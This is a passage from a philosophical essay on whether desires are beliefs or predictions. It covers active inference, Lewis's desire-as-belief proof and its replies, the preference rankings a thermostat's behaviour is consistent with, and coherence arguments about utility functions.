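So she drives over. But if wanting the pipes to survive made her more confident that they would, a stronger desire would lead her to do less to protect them. If it made her 99 percent confident, the expected loss from leaving them would be only 0.5, and she would stay at home.

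Defenders of the identity claim can reply that she leaves her stubborn prediction of intact pipes out of this calculation and plans with a second, more accurate one. This gives the right answer, but she now has two predictions about the same pipes. One responds to evidence about frost and the other determines what she tries to achieve, which is the distinction Demski was drawing.

Worley admitted he had no fully satisfying explanation of why we separate goals from beliefs if they are the same thing. He suggested that we notice goals through outgoing signals that usually lead to action, whereas beliefs stay internal. Demski replied that neither is closer to action than the other. A person can have a nearly impossible goal and never act on it, and someone who jumps at a scare in a film seems to be moved by something more like a belief.

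People also sometimes try to prevent what they predict, which is the opposite of what the identity claim suggests. In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone describe someone who predicts that he will drink too much on an evening out, so he takes less cash and asks his friends to keep an eye on him. If people acted to make their predictions come true, he would drink more, and his friends might encourage him because they had heard his prediction. Similarly, people who expect a stock market crash don't try to cause one.

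A defender can reply, as with the tennis player, that this forecast isn't stubborn enough to cause action. But the man could be as sure of it as he is that the sun will rise, so stubbornness can't just be confidence. Sun and Firestone consider two other replies. One is that he doesn't know what he predicts, although this would make people strangely ignorant of their own minds. The other is that he predicts he will either drink too much or take steps to prevent it, but that doesn't explain pessimists who do nothing, such as the investor who sees a crash coming and neither causes it nor tries to stop it.

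Sun and Firestone conclude that we reintroduce desires if we say that the brain acts on its optimistic predictions and not on its pessimistic ones. To be optimistic is, roughly, to predict that what one wants will happen. An optimistic ascetic looks forward to a day of solitary meditation, while another optimist looks forward to a feast with friends. A theorist could avoid the word "optimistic" and list the predictions that each person holds fixed, but the list would match the person's desires item by item, and it would not explain why the ascetic's list includes solitude.

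### Do people like what they can predict?

Worley's theory also implies that low prediction error feels good in itself. Demski thought evolution was more likely to have produced the opposite. He pointed to the bonuses for exploring that designers often give to learning agents, which reward them for entering unpredictable states. An agent that dislikes errors may still explore, in order to avoid more of them later, but it will explore less than an agent that likes surprises. (This is a weaker objection to active inference models that use expected free energy, since these reward an agent for gaining information.)

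Worley replied that one control system might monitor how much error the others report. If the error fell below its set point, it would send out a bad signal, which we would feel as restlessness. Demski doubted that this would work, because if every other part of the brain avoids error, the one part that seeks it would have to override or get around all the others before the person did anything curious.

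Demski himself suggested that people enjoy making progress in understanding things. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a listener's prediction error for a new song is 10 on first hearing and then 6, 3, 1 and 1, while her error for television static is always 10. If low error feels good, as Worley's theory holds, she should enjoy the song most at the end. If she instead enjoys reductions in error, her pleasure on the later hearings is 4, 3, 2 and 0, and static never gives her any. People do get tired of songs, as Demski's theory predicts, but they also return to old favourites, which fits Worley's better. Demski offered learning progress as only one of the things people value, so old favourites aren't a serious problem for his view.

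People can also seem to like predictability when they don't. Someone who has tried everything on a menu and found two dishes she loves will keep ordering them. Her choices become predictable, but so would those of almost any agent that had learned what it liked. To test whether she values predictability itself, we could offer her a choice between one of the two dishes for certain and a surprise that will be one or the other. If she likes them equally and cares only about the food, she won't mind which offer she takes, but if she also values predictability, she will refuse the surprise.

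Worley eventually conceded that what he had in mind looked increasingly like ordinary homeostatic control systems. He still found it useful to talk about prediction error, partly because it made his theory easier to compare with Friston's. But a set point need not be a prediction. If a thermostat is set to 20°C in a house with a broken boiler, the set point stays at 20 even if the rooms stay at 12 all winter, and nothing in the thermostat predicts that they will warm up. Another commenter suggested that one control system among many might handle prediction, while others regulate blood sugar, company and variety. A Humean could accept such a brain, because each controller has a sensor reading that should match the world and a set point that the world should be made to match.

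### Can one prediction do both jobs?

When a woman reaches for a mug, she knows that her hand is by her side and wants it to be at the mug. Yon and colleagues argue that a single state can't represent both facts, which is the objection from direction of fit applied to a particular mechanism. In the predictive account of movement, her brain falsely predicts that her hand is already at the mug, and her reflexes move her arm until the prediction is true. Her brain also has to give less weight to signals from the arm, which would otherwise correct the prediction. So a prediction firm enough to work as a desire can't also be an accurate belief about where her hand is.

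The philosopher Colin Klein has raised a similar difficulty about learning, which Junker and colleagues summarise. Suppose a man drinks because he predicts that he drinks water when he is thirsty. Like the woman's preference for warmth, this prediction has to resist evidence. But if he learns that the water is contaminated, the prediction should change at once. We could add an exception, so that he predicts that he drinks when thirsty unless the water is contaminated. Then we would also need exceptions for water that belongs to someone else, water he is saving for tomorrow, and so on with no obvious end.

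The man's choice is much easier to explain if his beliefs and desires are separate. Nobody has to build in the exceptions beforehand, because he works out what to do from what he wants and what he believes. In Klein's version, his desires change and he comes to prefer bottled drinks. It may be even simpler to say that he always wanted to avoid being ill, and that his new belief about the water leads him to choose bottled drinks.

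Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, also questions whether having fewer kinds of state makes a brain more efficient. Suppose you open your front door and see an elephant. In standard versions of the theory, the higher levels of your brain receive only a signal of how far their prediction was off. If the signal just means "wrong", they may need many guesses, like a parent offering one food after another to a toddler who only says no. If the signal is detailed enough to identify the elephant, the brain could have sent a description of the elephant instead. Klein accepts that error signals work well for some tasks, such as controlling movement. His argument weakens one reason for hoping that desires are predictions, but it doesn't show that they aren't.

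Junker and colleagues think that much of this debate confuses two theories. In the "optimistic" theory, stubborn predictions drive action directly, while in the "preference" theory, agents use expected free energy to compare plans. According to the optimistic theory, a dieter looking at a cake has to predict stubbornly that she won't eat it. According to the preference theory, she can recognise that eating the cake would satisfy one of her preferences and still choose a plan that fits her diet. The contaminated water is a problem only for the optimistic theory, because in the preference theory the man can predict that drinking will make him ill.

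They conclude that theorists must either insist that the mind contains only predictions, all updated by Bayes' rule, and leave parts of human action unexplained, or explain those parts by adding preferred outcomes, which work like desires. One of those parts is learning what one likes. An agent that learns its preferences by counting, like the one that came to prefer the hole in the frozen lake, doesn't use the fact that some dishes taste better than others, whereas people can often tell after a single bite whether they like a dish.

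Another of Junker and colleagues' arguments seems weaker. They say the optimistic theory can't explain how someone chooses between two equally attractive meals, because the two predictions would have the same precision. But equal utilities don't break a tie either. They think an intention may be needed to settle the choice, and if so, the Humean theory needs one too.

### Predictions that matter to someone

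Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer replied to these criticisms in 2022, arguing that active inference already has a place for desires. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld describe their example in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing* (2024). Three people want ice cream a lot, a little and not at all, and they differ in how far their present situation is from the one they prefer.

Suppose that all three have a 5 percent chance of getting ice cream if they stay at home and a 95 percent chance if they go to the shop. Their preference distributions assign probabilities of 0.95, 0.6 and 0.5 to having ice cream. If we leave out ambiguity, we can calculate how much going to the shop reduces the divergence between what each person predicts and what they prefer.

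| Person | Preference for ice cream | Reduction from going to the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Wants it a lot | 0.95 | 2.65 |
| Wants it a little | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Doesn't care | 0.5 | 0 |

The model handles the example well, but the three people make the same forecasts and differ only in their preference distributions. As Kiverstein and colleagues report, Smith and his co-authors identify desires with "Bayesian beliefs" at the mathematical level while keeping the everyday distinction between belief and desire at the psychological level. A Humean can agree with all of this. It supports the format claim and shows that someone can accept active inference without abolishing desire, but it gives no reason to think that wanting ice cream is a way of expecting it.

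Kiverstein and colleagues ask why a person couldn't have a large prediction error about ice cream and not care. They answer that errors motivate us through feeling. They start from "first priors", a term that Micah Allen and Manos Tsakiris introduced for the brain's privileged predictions about the body, such as its temperature. A departure from one of these predictions feels bad and prepares us to act. The feeling also helps determine which predictions receive high precision, and so which of them drive behaviour at a given moment.

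Bodily needs can't explain everything people want. Thrill-seekers, for example, risk their lives for fun. So Kiverstein and colleagues extend first priors to the habits and skills that make up a person's way of life, such as drinking coffee in the morning or doing a particular job. This helps explain why people can want things that don't help them survive, and why a disrupted routine can be upsetting. It works less well for desires that go against a person's way of life. If a woman who has smoked for thirty years wants to stop, her habits could explain her craving, but they don't readily explain her wish to stop.

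Using feelings to explain why some predictions motivate us also raises a problem. If a feeling is just another prediction error, we can ask again why it should move anyone. Kiverstein and colleagues adopt a definition of affect as a "lack of indifference", which answers the question because a person who isn't indifferent already cares. But then caring explains why certain predictions lead to action, while a reduction has to explain caring in terms of predictions.

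Krupnik wants to drop the division between belief and desire altogether, and holds that a desire is a belief about one's own feelings. At the highest level, someone who wants a candy consciously expects to feel better, and the candy is one way to fulfil that expectation. Habits can bypass this level, which is why people do many things without feeling any desire to do them.

But people often want to feel better even when they expect to feel worse. Krupnik discusses a hungry person who finds her fridge empty. Until she can get to a shop, she reduces her prediction error by predicting that she will feel worse for a while, and Krupnik treats this as desiring to feel worse. Most of us would say that she puts up with it. He similarly holds that people with disorders such as depression subjectively desire them despite the suffering. He can define "desire" this way, but we would still need words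 to distinguish dreading a bad week from hoping for one.

Krupnik connects the highest level of desire with the default mode network, a set of brain regions active when people aren't engaged in an outward task. Some studies link this network to impulsivity and to anhedonia, a loss of interest or pleasure. He says he knows of no data showing that its activity comes before a goal-directed desire and the associated release of dopamine, but he thinks a brain imaging study could look for this. A positive result would help to show where desires begin, but not whether the activity was a belief, a desire or both.

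### What the experiments separate

Clinical evidence seems to show that wanting and expecting are different kinds of mental state. Yon and colleagues point out that people with drug addictions can feel a strong compulsion to take a drug they expect to be unrewarding. Psychologists distinguish "liking" from "wanting" in such cases and have found that the two depend on separable mechanisms. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder may also feel a powerful urge to do something they believe will have no effect.

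These findings separate wanting a thing from expecting to enjoy it or benefit from it. They count against Krupnik's theory, at least if compulsions are desires in his sense. But on the identity claim, wanting a drug is expecting to take it, and an addicted person may well expect that. Yon and colleagues describe "wanting" here in terms of expectations about one's future actions. A better test would be someone who craves a drug but is certain that she won't get it, perhaps because she is locked in a hospital ward. If the craving persists, a defender of the identity claim has to say that she also has a prediction of taking the drug that her accurate forecast doesn't affect.

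Evidence about movement is harder for the defender to explain away. When something disturbs a person's arm as she reaches for an object, she can correct the movement midway. This requires accurate information about where her hand is, just when the predictive account requires her brain to give that information less weight. Yon and colleagues conclude that beliefs and desires may be indistinguishable at some levels of the brain but not at all of them. A defender could answer that one prediction guides the hand while another tracks it. Wanting and expecting would then be two states, but the defender could still say they are of the same kind.

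Leventov cited a different sort of experiment, in which cultured neurons in a dish learned to play the video game Pong without being told to. A commenter, citing the published statistics, noted that the average rally lasted about one hit and was only slightly longer between minutes 6 and 20 than in the first five minutes. Leventov also acknowledged that at this scale a form of reinforcement learning would be indistinguishable from active inference, so the experiment can't show that the neurons' goal, if they had one, was a prediction.

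Researchers on animal learning can separate expecting an outcome from wanting it by changing the outcome's value after training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rat has learned that the left lever delivers sugar water on 90 percent of presses and the right lever delivers food pellets on 60 percent. The experimenters take the rat away from the levers, let it drink sugar water and then make it ill. They disconnect both levers before returning it, so that pressing them provides no new evidence about what they deliver. If the rat now chooses the right lever, its desire has changed without such evidence.

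A result like this would refute the view that a rat most wants whatever it most expects to get. It would also be a problem for the optimistic theory, which would have to explain how a single illness overturned a prediction that was supposed to resist evidence. But it couldn't distinguish a Humean theory from an active inference model in which illness changes the preference distribution but not the forecasts. Both predict that the rat will switch levers, because both give it one state that represents what each lever produces and another that ranks those outcomes.

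## Can a desire be a belief that something would be good?

Someone who wants to reduce desires to beliefs could say that desires are beliefs about what would be good, rather than predictions. The woman in the mountain cabin knows that she will be cold until morning, but she may also be certain that being warm would be good. On this view, her desire for warmth is that belief, whether or not she expects to get warm. This avoids several problems with predictive theories. An investor who expects a crash doesn't think a crash would be good, and a prisoner can be sure of tomorrow's darkness while believing that light would be better.

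In *Are Desires Beliefs about Normative Reasons?*, Archer criticises the two most popular versions of the theory that desires are beliefs. In the first, to desire to do something is to believe that doing it is good. In the second, it is to believe that one has a normative reason to do it, that is, a consideration that counts in its favour.

In 1988 the philosopher David Lewis turned the idea into an equation:

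V(A) = P(Å)

According to what Lewis called the desire-as-belief thesis, how much a person wants A to be true equals how probable she thinks it is that A would be good. In symbols, V(A) = P(Å), where V(A) is the strength of her desire on a scale from 0 to 1, and Å, pronounced "A-halo", is the proposition that A would be good. Lewis stated the thesis in order to refute it. His paper, reprinted online as *Desire as belief* (Lewis, 2009), defends the Humean view that "we are moved entirely by desire".

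Suppose the woman has applied for a job. She thinks she has a 5 percent chance of getting it, and she is 90 percent sure that getting it would be good. If wanting the job were predicting that she will get it, her desire would have a strength of 0.05. By Lewis's equation, it has a strength of 0.9.

The equation is weaker than the claim that desires are beliefs. Bradley and Stefánsson (2016) point out in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance* that it only requires a rational person's desires to match her beliefs about what is good, so a Humean could accept it as a rule connecting two separate states. But if the equation is false, a rational person's desire for A can't be her degree of belief in Å, because one state can't have two different strengths.

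### Lewis's contradiction

Lewis's first proof was complicated, and in 1996 he published a simpler one. Besides the equation, it uses four assumptions.

- Value is evidential, meaning that V(A) is Jeffrey's probability-weighted average over the ways A could come true.
- People learn by conditioning. When someone learns E, her probability for any proposition X becomes P(X|E).
- Goodness has only two levels, so A would either be good or not.
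- Learning that A is true doesn't change V(A). Philosophers call this assumption Invariance.

If the woman always satisfies the equation, she must still satisfy it after learning that she has the job. Her value for the job is then P(Å|A). By Invariance, this is the same as her value before, which was P(Å). So P(Å|A) = P(Å), which means that A and Å are independent, and learning that she has the job cannot change how likely she thinks it is that the job would be good.

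Her beliefs may be like this at one moment, but they won't stay that way. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that she will get the job and, independently, an even chance that it would be good. A friend at the firm knows both answers and tells her only that at least one is yes, so she learns "A or Å".

| Possibility | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| She gets the job, and it would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
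| She gets the job, and it wouldn't be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| She doesn't get it, and it would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| She doesn't get it, and it wouldn't be good | 1/4 | 0 |

P(Å) has risen from 1/2 to 2/3. After the friend's remark, though, both ways she could get the job are still possible and equally likely, so P(Å|A) is still 1/2. The value of the job is an average over the same two possibilities with the same weights, so it also stays at 1/2. But the equation now requires it to be 2/3.

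Hájek and Pettit (2004) note in *Desire Beyond Belief* that requiring V(A) and P(Å) to be only roughly equal, or proportional, wouldn't help, because either can be much higher than the other. If the friend had said instead that the woman won't get the job unless it would be good, P(Å) would again have risen to 2/3. But in every remaining case where she got the job, it would have been good, so the value of getting it should have risen to 1.

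There are exceptions. For example, if the woman were already certain that the job would be good, the friend's remark couldn't make her more confident. The title of *Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference* (1995) summarizes the exceptions to a related proof. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz also points out that a similar equality can hold for a particular person's beliefs, even though it can't hold for every rational set of beliefs. Lewis's proof therefore allows someone's desires to match her current beliefs about the good, but it shows that she can't guarantee they will still match no matter what she learns later.

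Some philosophers have hoped to escape Lewis's proof by dropping its evidential assumption. Causal decision theory weights outcomes by how likely an act is to cause them, rather than by how likely they are given that the act is performed. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, argues that versions of the proof still work on some formulations of causal decision theory, and that the one formulation on which the original arguments can't be stated is objectionable for other reasons.

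### Does getting something change its value?

Critics have attacked invariance more than the other assumptions. Stefánsson's *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability* (2014) argues that it is inconsistent with Jeffrey's theory, which Lewis relies on for the evidential assumption. In the usual interpretation, V(A) measures how welcome the news of A would be. Bradley and Stefánsson give the example of someone who is almost certain to survive the day. Hearing that she will survive would hardly excite her, though hearing that she won't would be devastating.

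The inconsistency comes from tautologies, such as "she will get the job or she won't". Call this one T. It is never news, so its value should never change. By Jeffrey's averaging rule,

V(T) = P(A) × V(A) + P(not A) × V(not A)

When the woman becomes certain of A, the right-hand side reduces to V(A), so V(A) must equal V(T). Suppose a good job is worth 1 to her, a bad job 0, missing a good job 0, and missing a bad one 0.2. Getting the job is worth 0.5 on average, not getting it 0.1, and the tautology 0.3. Once she has the job, the news that she has it is worth 0.3 instead of 0.5. Bradley and Stefánsson find the same idea in Plato's *Symposium*, where Socrates claims that people desire only what they don't have.

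Lewis's proof fails without Invariance, but dropping Invariance doesn't make the equation true. After the friend says that at least one answer is yes, the three remaining possibilities have an average value of 0.333. To keep the tautology's value at 0.3, the woman subtracts 0.033 from every value, which leaves the job worth 0.467, even further from 2/3 than before.

The change in value comes from resetting the zero of the scale after each piece of news, and Bradley and Stefánsson stress that the woman's ranking of possible worlds needn't change. But if a theorist keeps the zero fixed, Invariance holds again and the contradiction returns.

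Lewis thought that his opponents were committed to Invariance anyway. He considered possibilities described so completely that the descriptions include every truth about what is good. We evaluate such a possibility by what its description counts as good, not by our own opinions about goodness. He imagined a case in which pain is the only good thing and everyone is about to suffer excruciating pain forever. Lewis said he had to value this case highly, although he thought it almost certainly false.

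Bradley and Stefánsson reply that such a description would have to include whether it would be good for the description itself to be true. Someone can think that rain would be good tomorrow without accepting propositions that evaluate themselves. Bradley and List (2009) argue in *Desire-as-belief revisited* that people may also have preferences about the standards of goodness. A decathlete who sprints poorly but jumps well would prefer the scoring to favour the high jump. If she learned that she was going to sprint well after all, she might prefer it to favour sprinting. Her evaluation of a world, including its standards, can therefore depend on what she expects to happen.

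### Learning only facts

Bradley and List also show how to keep both the equation and Invariance. They divide each possible world into a factual part, such as who gets which job, and an evaluative part, which settles what would be good. They then assume that a world's probability is the product of the probabilities of its two parts. If A is purely factual and Å purely evaluative, the two are independent, and they remain independent however many facts the woman learns.

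The friend's remark is excluded because it mixes the two kinds of proposition, connecting a fact about the job market to a truth about value. Bradley and List think that once someone has learned such a connection, we should no longer expect Invariance to hold. In their view, nobody would plausibly insist on the equation, Invariance and the possibility of such connections all at once.

However, their solution can't account for much of ordinary learning. Under it, factual discoveries never change the woman's opinion about what would be good, but most people would think less of a job after hearing that the last three people in it had resigned. Bradley and List can reply that "getting the job" is too vague, and that the equation should apply only to complete descriptions of the facts. They consider this the least objectionable version of the equation. But that version doesn't cover most things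 people want, like a job or a cup of tea.

### Conditional belief

In *Defending desire-as-belief* (Price, 1989), the philosopher Huw Price proposed a different equation:

V(A) = P(Å|A)

In this version, how much the woman wants the job depends on how likely it is to be good if she gets it. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, explains that Lewis's argument can't refute this version. In the example, the strength of her desire, V(A), and the probability that the job is good given that she gets it, P(Å|A), are both 1/2 before and after the friend's remark.

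Price gives up the direct link between wanting something and believing that it would be good. The woman might be 80 percent sure that the job would be good, but also think that the firm would offer it to her only if better candidates had found out something terrible about it. If P(Å|A), the probability she gives to the job being good if she gets it, is 0.3, then on Price's view her desire for the job has a strength of 0.3.

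Lewis replied in his 1996 paper that Price's equation is another theory in disguise. We can see why by applying it to a complete possible world, w. The description of w already settles whether w would be good, so the probability that w is good, given w, must be 1 or 0. Let G be the set of worlds for which it is 1. Since V(A) is an average over the worlds in which A is true,

V(A) = P(G|A)

Lewis called this Desire by Necessity, and he didn't try to refute it. According to Campbell, Lewis objected that it makes any two rational people with the same beliefs want exactly the same things, because G stands for a single objective good. Lewis had been arguing against a milder view, that beliefs determine desires but rational people with the same evidence can still differ in what they value.

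Campbell answers that each person can have her own G. This restores the milder view, but it also makes the equation much less informative. If G contains whichever worlds the woman prefers, a Humean can accept the equation too, as ordinary expected value with utilities of 1 and 0.

Campbell also accuses Lewis of begging the question. He argues that if the original equation is true, P(Å) must always equal the probability that something good happens given A, so A and Å must stay independent. But the friend's remark raises the probability of any ordinary proposition Å from 1/2 to 2/3, while every probability conditional on A stays the same. So Campbell's Å can't be an ordinary proposition, which is true in a fixed set of worlds. He recognises that Lewis published a general argument of this kind in 1976, originally about "if" sentences, but he regards it as controversial and as a different objection.

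### Better than good

Allowing only two levels of goodness causes trouble even without a proof. Bradley and Stefánsson imagine that two friends, Ann and Bob, may drown after falling overboard. You are nearly certain that saving Ann would be good, and you want to save both friends about twice as much as you want to save her alone. If P(Å), your probability that saving Ann would be good, is 0.9, then your probability that saving both would be good has to be about 1.8. To keep that probability below 1, you would have to be less than 50% confident that saving Ann would be good. With six friends in the water, your confidence about each one could be at most one in six. The same example counts against causal versions of the equation that have only two levels.

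The equation fails here because it uses probability to measure two different things, how sure someone is that an outcome would be good and how good it would be. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, separates them. Let Gᵢ be the proposition that the world is good to degree i. Then

V(A) = Σ i × P(Gᵢ|A)

On this view, the strength of a desire matches the expected goodness of its object. Suppose you are 90 percent sure that saving Ann would be good to degree 10, and 90 percent sure that saving both friends would be good to degree 20. If you think the goodness would otherwise be 0 in each case, your desires have strengths 9 and 18. Broome thinks that Humeans and their opponents should both accept this formula, since they disagree only about what makes a world good. Humeans think that people's desires ultimately determine how good a world is.

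That neutrality makes Broome's formula easy to accept, but accepting it doesn't reduce desire to belief. Bradley and Stefánsson show that the formula is Jeffrey's averaging rule with the worlds sorted by value. The formula may also have problems, because Nissan-Rozen (2015) proves in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis* that it can be combined with three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases.

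### When "good" changes its meaning

Hájek and Pettit drop Lewis's assumption that Å is the same proposition before and after the friend speaks. They suggest that "good" may be indexical, like "here", so its reference depends on the speaker's state of mind. "The job would be good" might mean "I approve of my getting the job". When the woman's beliefs and values change, the sentence expresses a different proposition, which could have exactly the probability the equation requires.

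Lewis had anticipated this reply and thought it too easy. If we can choose a new proposition each time, we only have to find one with the right probability. After the friend's remark, the woman's value for the job is 1/2. No proposition built from her three remaining possibilities has that probability, but "this coin will land heads" does, even though it has nothing to do with the job being good.

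Defenders of an indexical theory therefore have to explain what makes a proposition the right one. Approval is a natural answer, but a belief about what one approves of is a belief about one's own attitudes, so those attitudes can't consist in it. Appealing to approval also makes disagreement puzzling. If Ann calls the job good and Bob denies it, she has reported her approval and he his disapproval, and both may be correct. Hájek and Pettit answer that people who assume they are alike will treat such a difference as a sign that one of them has made a mistake, which gives them something to discuss.

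They find a more promising example in the word "right". On one theory of ethics, the right act for a person is the one with the best expected results according to her own probabilities. So which act is right for her changes whenever she learns something relevant, and it doesn't depend on what she approves of. But the theory still needs a standard for which results are good.

Bradley and Stefánsson need shifting propositions too. In their version of Broome's formula, learning A changes the values of some worlds, so a different set of worlds is "good to degree 5" afterwards. This keeps the formula consistent, but it means the woman's values help to determine what her beliefs about goodness are about.

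### What the proof rules out

Lewis's derivation doesn't depend on what Å means. Å could be "the job would make her happy" or "her doctor would recommend it", so the proof applies whether or not we can define "good" in factual terms. If Å is A itself, the equation becomes V(A) = P(A), the simplest theory on which wanting is predicting. This version can be refuted in fewer steps. If the woman gives herself an even chance of getting the job, learning that she has it raises P(A) from 0.5 to 1, but by Invariance V(A) stays at 0.5. This argument doesn't apply to stubborn predictions, but only because they don't change by conditioning as other beliefs do.

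The difficulty is that the value of A depends only on what would be the case if A were true, whereas the probability of a proposition depends on every possibility. When the friend rules out one of the ways of not getting the job, P(Å) changes but the job's value doesn't. A conditional probability like P(G|A) doesn't change either, because it is the ratio P(A and G)/P(A), which has the same form as Nesov's Q(A)/P(A). Probabilities can therefore represent how much someone wants A, but only if we are first given G, and we can't work out from her predictions which worlds belong in G.

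A separate preference distribution avoids the contradiction because it doesn't have to match the woman's predictions. With a temperature of 1, her utilities of 1, 0, 0 and 0.2 become preference probabilities of 0.458, 0.168, 0.168 and 0.206. After the friend's remark, her predictions change to 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 0, but her preference distribution stays the same. It still assigns 0.206 to missing a bad job, although she now knows that won't happen, because this number represents only how much she would like that outcome. If she also conditioned her preference distribution on the remark, the 0.206 would fall to 0, giving an outcome she had mildly liked a utility of minus infinity.

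## Does acting on a model amount to having a preference ordering?

A theorist who can't find preferences among an agent's predictions might ask whether the agent needs any. Perhaps the agent needs only a model of its surroundings and a way of acting on it, with no internal ranking of outcomes.

Nesov thought agents do have a preference ordering. In the 2009 LessWrong thread on utility functions, he defined a preference as an order on lotteries over possible worlds, which usually include the agent. The agent looks for actions that would rank the actual world as high as possible, given what it knows. The thread's main defender of the content claim thought this technical notion was useful but had little to do with what people ordinarily mean by preferring something. He also objected that an agent acts only within its model of the world, and that "preference" is a label observers put on behaviour.

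Nesov answered the objection about models by pointing out that an agent's model also describes the agent's own actions. The woman in the cold flat compares two plans in her head, but then she flips a real switch that turns on a real heater. If her model is wrong, the room may stay cold, but that only means she can fail. The objection about labels is harder to answer, as the defender's favourite example, a thermostat, shows.

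### A thermostat set to 20 degrees

A simple thermostat switches the boiler on when its sensor reads less than 20°C and off when it reads more. It represents the temperature at its sensor and the number 20, but not the boiler or what the boiler does to the room. If an electrician connects it to an air conditioner by mistake, it will switch on the cooling at 19°C and leave it running as the room gets colder.

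A more expensive thermostat might learn that the house warms by two degrees an hour. To bring the house from 15 degrees to 20 by seven in the morning, it starts the boiler at half past four. This thermostat has a simple world model and acts on what it predicts.

But neither thermostat has a clear ranking of 15, 19 and 25 degrees. If we allow ties, there are thirteen ways to rank three temperatures, and all thirteen fit a thermostat whose boiler can always bring the room to 20. Its behaviour suggests that 20 is best but doesn't show how the others rank, since the room only passes through 15 and 19 on the way to 20. On a very cold night, when the boiler runs constantly and the room never gets above 19, the thermostat keeps the room at 19 instead of letting it fall to 15. We might then say that it prefers 19 to 15, but five of the thirteen rankings would still be possible.

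To get all five, suppose each degree below 20 costs one unit of utility, and vary the cost of each degree above 20.

| Cost of each degree above 20 | Utility of 15, 19 and 25 | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −5, −1, −0.5 | 25, then 19, then 15 |
| 0.2 | −5, −1, −1 | 19 and 25 tied, then 15 |
| 0.5 | −5, −1, −2.5 | 19, then 25, then 15 |
| 1 | −5, −1, −5 | 19, then 15 and 25 tied |
| 2 | −5, −1, −10 | 19, then 15, then 25 |

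The boiler goes on and off at the same moments in every row, but the people who live in the house can choose between the rows. A couple with a newborn might prefer the house at 25 rather than 15, while a couple worried about their gas bill might prefer 15. Nothing in either thermostat corresponds to this difference.

### Preference as an observer's label

The defender thought that any preferences a burglar alarm might have about burglars belong to whoever made it. By analogy, human preferences would belong to natural selection. But natural selection doesn't prefer anything, so he concluded that there are no preferences in the world, only behaviour.

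This argument depends on confusing where a preference came from with who has it. A mother may raise her son to love music because she wants company at concerts, but he still loves it himself. A label can also describe something real even though observers apply it. An observer who says that the thermostat prefers 25 degrees to 20 will be wrong about when the boiler comes on. The thermostat's behaviour rules out some labels but not others, and a person's behaviour rules out far more because people face many more kinds of choice.

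The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" is a more careful version of the defender's view. Someone taking this stance ignores a system's physical workings and predicts what it will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes a stricter test, checking whether the system's physical dynamics are consistent with such an interpretation. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent can't observe everything that matters.) The researcher supplies the system and a problem with a goal, then checks whether the system's internal states work as beliefs about the problem and whether it acts optimally given those beliefs and the goal. The same thermostat could presumably pass this test with several different goals.

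In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) attribute to a system "normative-epistemic states", which combine features of beliefs and desires. They also define a version of Bayesian updating for these states that uses both values and evidence. As with Nesov's two measures, an observer can describe a system's behaviour without separating what the system expects from what it prefers.

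Some AI researchers now deliberately use the language of motivation this way. Redwood Research's *the behavioral selection model* treats an AI system's motivations as a model of its inputs and outputs that helps predict its decisions, and makes no claim that anything inside the system is structured like a motivation. One of its examples is that code should have a closing bracket after an opening one. This usage is harmless if everyone remembers what it means, but a motivation in this sense needn't involve ranking outcomes.

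### A utility function for a rock

If preferences are only labels, we can give one to anything. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, describes how to do this in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a an action. Then define

U(h, a) = 1 if the system would do a after h, and 0 otherwise

The system gets the maximum utility at every step, whatever it does. A robot that only twitches maximises this function perfectly. So does an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with the letter A, and so does a rock, if we count lying still as an action.

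The construction makes "this system maximises utility" true of everything, so we learn nothing about a system by hearing it. We also can't use the utility function to predict what a system will do, because we have to know that before we can write the function. The correctly connected thermostat gets a utility of 1 for warming a cold room, and the one connected to the air conditioner gets 1 for cooling it. Neither function ranks 15, 19 and 25 degrees, because the thermostat gets 1 at every temperature as long as its switch is in the usual position.

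In another LessWrong discussion, a commenter defended the same construction as a way to compare agents, such as a human and a machine. When asked for an example where it helped, he said only that it provides a general framework. But if each agent gets a utility of 1 for doing whatever it does, comparing their utility functions shows only that they behave differently.

The construction also makes the format claim look less impressive. Suppose a robot can either twitch or keep still, and we assign twitching a utility one unit higher. The exponential rule with a temperature of 1 then gives the robot a preference distribution with a probability of 0.73 on twitching. So if we may describe outcomes however we like, we can write the "preferences" of any system as probabilities, even if it has none.

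Shah imagines a robot that has an excellent model of the world and can predict how to bring about various results. It only twitches, though, because its predictions have no effect on its movements. He agrees that nobody would build such a robot, but it is possible, so even a perfect predictor may have no preferences.

### What coherence arguments establish

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is more informative than Shah's construction because it concerns preferences between lotteries. Take the woman who is indifferent between a tepid room and a gamble with a one in five chance of a warm room and otherwise a cold one. If she satisfies the theorem's conditions, she must prefer an even chance of warm or cold to the tepid room, and we can predict this without seeing her make the choice. We can do so because the same outcomes come up in many choices. If outcomes are whole histories of the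 universe, each occurs at most once, and we can always put the one an agent brought about at the top of its ranking.

As Shah explains, the theorem applies to someone who already has probabilities and a complete, consistent preference ordering. It doesn't show that anyone has such an ordering.

Coherence arguments try to fill this gap by showing that agents without a preference ordering will do badly by their own standards. Suppose a man prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea, and will pay 10p to swap his drink for one he prefers. He starts with tea, pays for cocoa, pays again for coffee, and pays a third time to get his tea back. He now has the same drink and 30p less. His strategy is dominated, which means that another strategy, in this case keeping his tea, never does worse and sometimes does better.

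This is a good reason to avoid circular preferences, but not a reason to have preferences in the first place. Shah points out that there is no particular way to exploit the twitching robot, which doesn't seem to prefer anything.

The arguments also don't show that a preference ordering has to be complete. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that none of the theorems people usually cite implies that agents who can't be represented as maximising expected utility are liable to pursue dominated strategies.

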